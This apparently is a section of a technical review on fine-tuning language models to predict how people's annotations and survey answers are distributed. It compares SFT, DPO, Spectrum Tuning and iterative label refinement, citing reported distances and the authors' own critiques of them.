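The best direct evidence comes from opinion surveys, where the share of people choosing each answer is calculated from far more than five people. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners, Democrats and people without a high school diploma. The model reads a description of the group and a question, and training minimises the KL divergence between the group's shares and the model's probabilities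 for the answers, which differs from cross-entropy on soft labels only by a constant.

They tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. The table gives the Wasserstein distance to the human shares.

| Model | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

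Giving every answer equal probability scores 0.178, so Llama-2-7B's predictions of these shares were almost useless before training. To see how close a perfect model could get, Suh and colleagues resampled the respondents and compared each new sample with the original, which gave a distance of 0.031. Training closed a little under half of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter models' scores and 0.031. On 133 questions from a different organisation's survey, the distance for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.206 to 0.121.

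They also trained Llama-2-7B on different versions of the same answers:

| Training target | Distance |
|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 0.163 |
| 50 copies of each question, answered in proportion to the shares | 0.110 |
| 100 copies | 0.107 |
| The shares themselves | 0.106 |

Training on the majority answer was barely better than no training. Training on the copies, which are effectively individual labels, did almost as well as training on the shares. Suh and colleagues argue that the remaining difference is too large to come from rounding the shares to whole copies, but the difference is 0.004 and they estimate the rounding error with 50 copies at 0.01. Individual labels and shares therefore look equivalent as training targets here, as expected from the algebra.

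The choice of starting model makes only a modest difference after training. Before training, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308, much worse than giving every answer equal probability, because it put most of its probability on one answer. After training it scored 0.109, nearly as good as the base model. But it was still clearly worse on the other organisation's questions (0.148 against 0.121), so a base model is the safer choice.

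An annotation project may not see similar gains, because each share will be based on far fewer people. Suh and colleagues also found that a quarter of the data gave 72% to 78% of the improvement, and they estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that closing the rest of the gap would be expensive.

Suh and colleagues didn't train a DPO model, so they couldn't compare it with SFT. DPO did worse than SFT in the survey experiments by Yao and colleagues, but that doesn't settle the matter because the rejected views were random and not sampled from the model.

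### One model for many kinds of disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks where answers vary, including opinions, ratings by individual people and random draws, and held some back for testing. Spectrum Tuning is SFT on the rest. Each training text describes the task, then lists a series of inputs and outputs, and the loss covers only the outputs. This trains the model to spread its probability over the plausible answers at first, then adjust as earlier outputs in the text show what the particular person or process tends to produce.

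Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to pretrained models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training data. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution was 0.083 for the pretrained models, 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. For Llama-3.1-8B on a survey of global opinions, the figures were 0.108, 0.091 and 0.163 respectively.

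Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. These gains are modest, but the models had no labels from the test datasets, and an annotation project would have such labels. With equally small training sets, training on tasks with varied answers gave a lower divergence (0.086) than training on tasks with one right answer (0.111).

The high divergence of the instruction-tuned models is a reason to be cautious about starting from one, but it doesn't show that DPO is at fault. Instruction tuning usually combines SFT on single answers with some form of preference training, and either could make a model overconfident. The paper also overstates the pattern when it says that these models did worse than the pretrained ones on every task. On random draws from an urn, the instruction-tuned Llama was closer to the target than the pretrained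 one (0.086 against 0.124).

### The 2025 competition

Leonardelli and colleagues describe nine of the entries in their Learning With Disagreements competition, none of which trained on preference pairs. The table shows the three best systems overall and their distances from the annotators' shares, measured by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase and by Manhattan distance for irony and VariErr. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which for a yes-or-no label is twice the total variation.

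| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | VariErr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

All three systems predicted individual annotators' ratings and then added up the predictions. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winner, which starts from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model after Spectrum Tuning. Its prompt contains an average of 16 to 35 of the annotator's earlier ratings, depending on the dataset, and SFT trains the model to predict that person's other ratings. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), only prompts a language model with examples of each annotator's past labels. The third system, a BERT model with far fewer than 8 billion parameters,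 treats every combination of text and annotator as a separate training example.

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. Without SFT on the dataset itself, the distance rose from 0.746 to 0.963 on sarcasm and from 0.422 to 0.486 on irony. On the paraphrase and VariErr data, SFT made no clear difference. Those two datasets have only about 1,500 training ratings each, compared with 25,574 for sarcasm and 60,471 for irony, and only 50 test items. Keeping only one example from each annotator in the prompt raised the distance on the paraphrase data from 1.20 to 2.27.

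Small models needed training to do well. Without it, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same kind of prompt scored 3.24 on the paraphrase data, no better than giving every item the same distribution. A team that trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, tied for first place on irony with 0.428.

The distance of 0.42 is hard to judge because the organisers give no human baseline. The irony items have about five annotators each. For an item that truly splits people 60/40, a model that predicted exactly 60/40 would still be 0.33 away from the five votes on average. Some of the remaining distance must therefore be due to chance.

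The BERT model's wins on VariErr and the paraphrase data may not carry over to unannotated items or new annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the leading systems' success there to their use of annotators' written explanations. If a system could read the explanations for the test items, it had information that doesn't exist until a person has annotated them. The competition also tested only annotators who were in the training data.

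### A small model against prompted GPT models

The most striking result for SFT in a very small model is still Wang and Lee's. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, reached an alpha of 0.577, against 0.246 for the best prompted GPT model. The difference is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.23. Adding examples to the prompt didn't help the GPT models, and GPT-4o's alpha fell to 0.01.

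The true advantage is probably smaller, because reworded copies of the same item may be in both the training and the test data. Without the copies, alpha was 0.43 to 0.44. That estimate is safer but may still be too high, because the dataset's 679 answers cover only 97 questions. Unless the split kept all answers to a question together, the model had already seen other answers to most of the test questions.

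Part of the gap may also come from how people used the scale, which ran from −2 to 2. If a GPT model ranked the answers exactly as people did but scored each one a point higher, its alpha would be much lower. SFT teaches the model where these annotators set the boundaries between scores, which a short prompt may not do. This helps with annotation, but it doesn't mean the small model understands the answers better.

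Wang and Lee kept two sets of human scores for each answer instead of forcing a consensus, which is consistent with the argument for training on every label. They didn't test DPO, so their study shows only how well SFT performs on its own.

*Predicting Human Preferences using a Multi-head BERT Classifier* (Andresen, Hyrve and Løvaas, 2025) compares a BERT classifier with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO, but it provides almost no evidence about how SFT compares with DPO. The BERT classifier predicted which of two replies people thought better overall 57.6% of the time, and the Llama model did so 53.5% of the time. However, DPO had trained Llama to write better chatbot replies, not to judge them. There were also only 99 test items, and always giving the most common label would have scored 56.6%.

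### Using comparisons to repair the human answers

SFT copies mistakes as faithfully as it copies judgements. If the human answers are hasty, one can collect comparisons and run DPO, or use the same comparisons to improve the answers and then repeat SFT. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, propose the latter. Each round has five steps:

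1. Split the human answers into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with SFT.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen.
4. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing answer where the annotator prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, and train a fresh model on the result.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its training answers, but on prompts it hasn't seen, it is often more accurate than the people or models it learned from.

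In the main experiments, a small model with 2 or 7 billion parameters stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote the answers and judged the comparisons used to train a larger model with 7 or 70 billion parameters. In all four settings, which covered school maths, database queries and safe instruction-following, label refinement improved the larger model more than DPO did. DPO after SFT improved the model little or not at all compared with SFT alone, and sometimes made it worse.

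Ye and colleagues trace this to beta. When many of the comparisons are wrong, a low beta lets the model learn the errors, and a high beta keeps it too close to an already flawed SFT model. When all the comparisons were correct, DPO did improve on SFT, and lower betas worked better, so bad comparisons were a large part of the problem.

A test with real people gave a milder version of the same result. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement had improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO had at any of the four betas. Ye and colleagues note that DPO behaved much as it did with reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably good at comparing answers even in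 a hurry.

Label refinement suits errors, but it would handle disagreement badly because it would inflate the majority label's share. Suppose the human labels and the model's proposals for a group of similar posts are each "toxic" 60% of the time, independently, and a random annotator settles every case where they differ. Both labels are "toxic" in 36% of cases and they differ in 48%, and the annotator picks "toxic" in 60% of those. The share of "toxic" labels rises to 65% after one round and 69% after two, and it keeps rising towards 100%. The 15% limit would only slow this down. A project that wants the label distribution should use the method only for mistakes that the original annotators would correct.

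### Where pairs keep an advantage

Pairs are more useful for written comments than for labels. Nobody can count the share of annotators who would write a particular sentence, and SFT trains the model to reproduce the one recorded comment word for word. A comparison shows which of two comments people prefer, whatever their wording. In the teaching study, SFT's comments were less accurate than DPO's, even though SFT changed the mix of comments far more. Spectrum Tuning, which trains for variety, didn't improve the Gemma model's results on one set of open-ended chat prompts, and the tuned model often ignored requirements such as "In five words".

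Pairs are also useful when the model has a known bad habit. If a model ends every comment with the same empty praise, SFT can weaken the habit only by making other endings more likely. A pair can target the praise directly by rejecting a comment that includes it and choosing a version that leaves it out. Because the two comments are so similar, training on them risks likelihood displacement, so the project should check that the chosen comments haven't become less likely too.

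Comparisons can also save time. Ye and colleagues allowed their workers 30 seconds to a minute for a comparison, half the time they allowed for writing an answer. Comparisons are worth collecting when people can reliably recognise a good comment but would write a poor one themselves. They save little time with labels, because choosing between "toxic" and "harmless" takes about as long as giving the label.
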